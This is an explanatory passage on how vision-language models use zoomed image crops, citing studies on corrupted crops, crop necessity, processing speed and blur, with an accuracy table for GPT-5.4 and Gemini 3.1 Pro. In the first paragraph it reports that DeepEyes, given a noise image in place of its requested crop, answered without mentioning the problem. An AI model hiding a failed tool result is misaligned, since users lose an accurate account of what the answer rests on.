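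*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) replaced the crops that models requested with random regions, noise or blank images to test whether the models would detect the problem. In one example, Mini-o3 identified a random region as not the one it had requested and tried again. In another, DeepEyes received noise and answered without mentioning it. The Qwen3-VL models lost much less accuracy with blank crops than with random regions, so they seem to detect an obvious failure more easily than a plausible crop of the wrong region.

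A correct answer after zooming does not prove that the crop helped. *R²* (2026) counts a crop as necessary only if it makes clear a relevant detail that was hard to make out before. If the detail was already clear, the crop is redundant, even when the answer is right.

Unnecessary crops also take time. *Q-Zoom* (2026) presents a method that adapts its processing to the question. The paper reports that, on the same Qwen model, this method runs more than ten times as fast as AdaptVision, which learns when to request more detail.

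### Zooming into a blurred image

Enlarging a blurred image adds pixels but no information, because the blur grows with the letters and the contrast between their strokes stays the same.

Zooming can still help with a blurred image if the blur left detail that resizing would remove. After a 3-pixel blur, a crop can't recover the A4 page's 10-point type, but in 20-point type the strokes are 12 pixels apart and keep 29% of their contrast. LLaVA-1.5's usual preprocessing would merge these strokes, while a full-size crop would preserve their remaining contrast.

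A full-size crop gives the model finer detail than a shrunken image of the whole page, but it also keeps noise that shrinking would have averaged out.

*VisualNeedle* (2026) measured the effect of blurred crops on two hosted models. The models searched crowded images for small details, and the researchers altered each crop before returning it. The table shows the resulting accuracy:

| Crop returned to the model | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
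|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31.2% | 56.0% |
| Random region | 23.7% | 25.7% |
| Pixelated | 12.7% | 17.3% |
| Blurred | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| Black | 8.3% | 12.0% |

Blurred crops were only 2 to 3 points better than black ones, although they still showed the general scene. Random regions did better than blurred crops of the requested region, perhaps because some happened to contain the answer. The researchers blurred only the crops, so the test does not measure how well zooming works when the original photograph is blurred.

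Taesiri and colleagues found a similar limit with natural images. For 0.39% of the images, none of the ImageNet-trained classifiers they tested recognised any of the 324 versions. These images included blurred, dark and noisy photographs.

Zooming can at least help a model recognise damage in an image. In an example from *Zoom-IQA* (2026), a model that rates image quality examined a crop of a flower, found severe motion blur or missed focus, and lowered its rating from 2.91 to 2.83.

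Zooming could also make a model look less robust in a corruption test, because a model that can read small print on the clean page starts with higher accuracy, which can then fall further.
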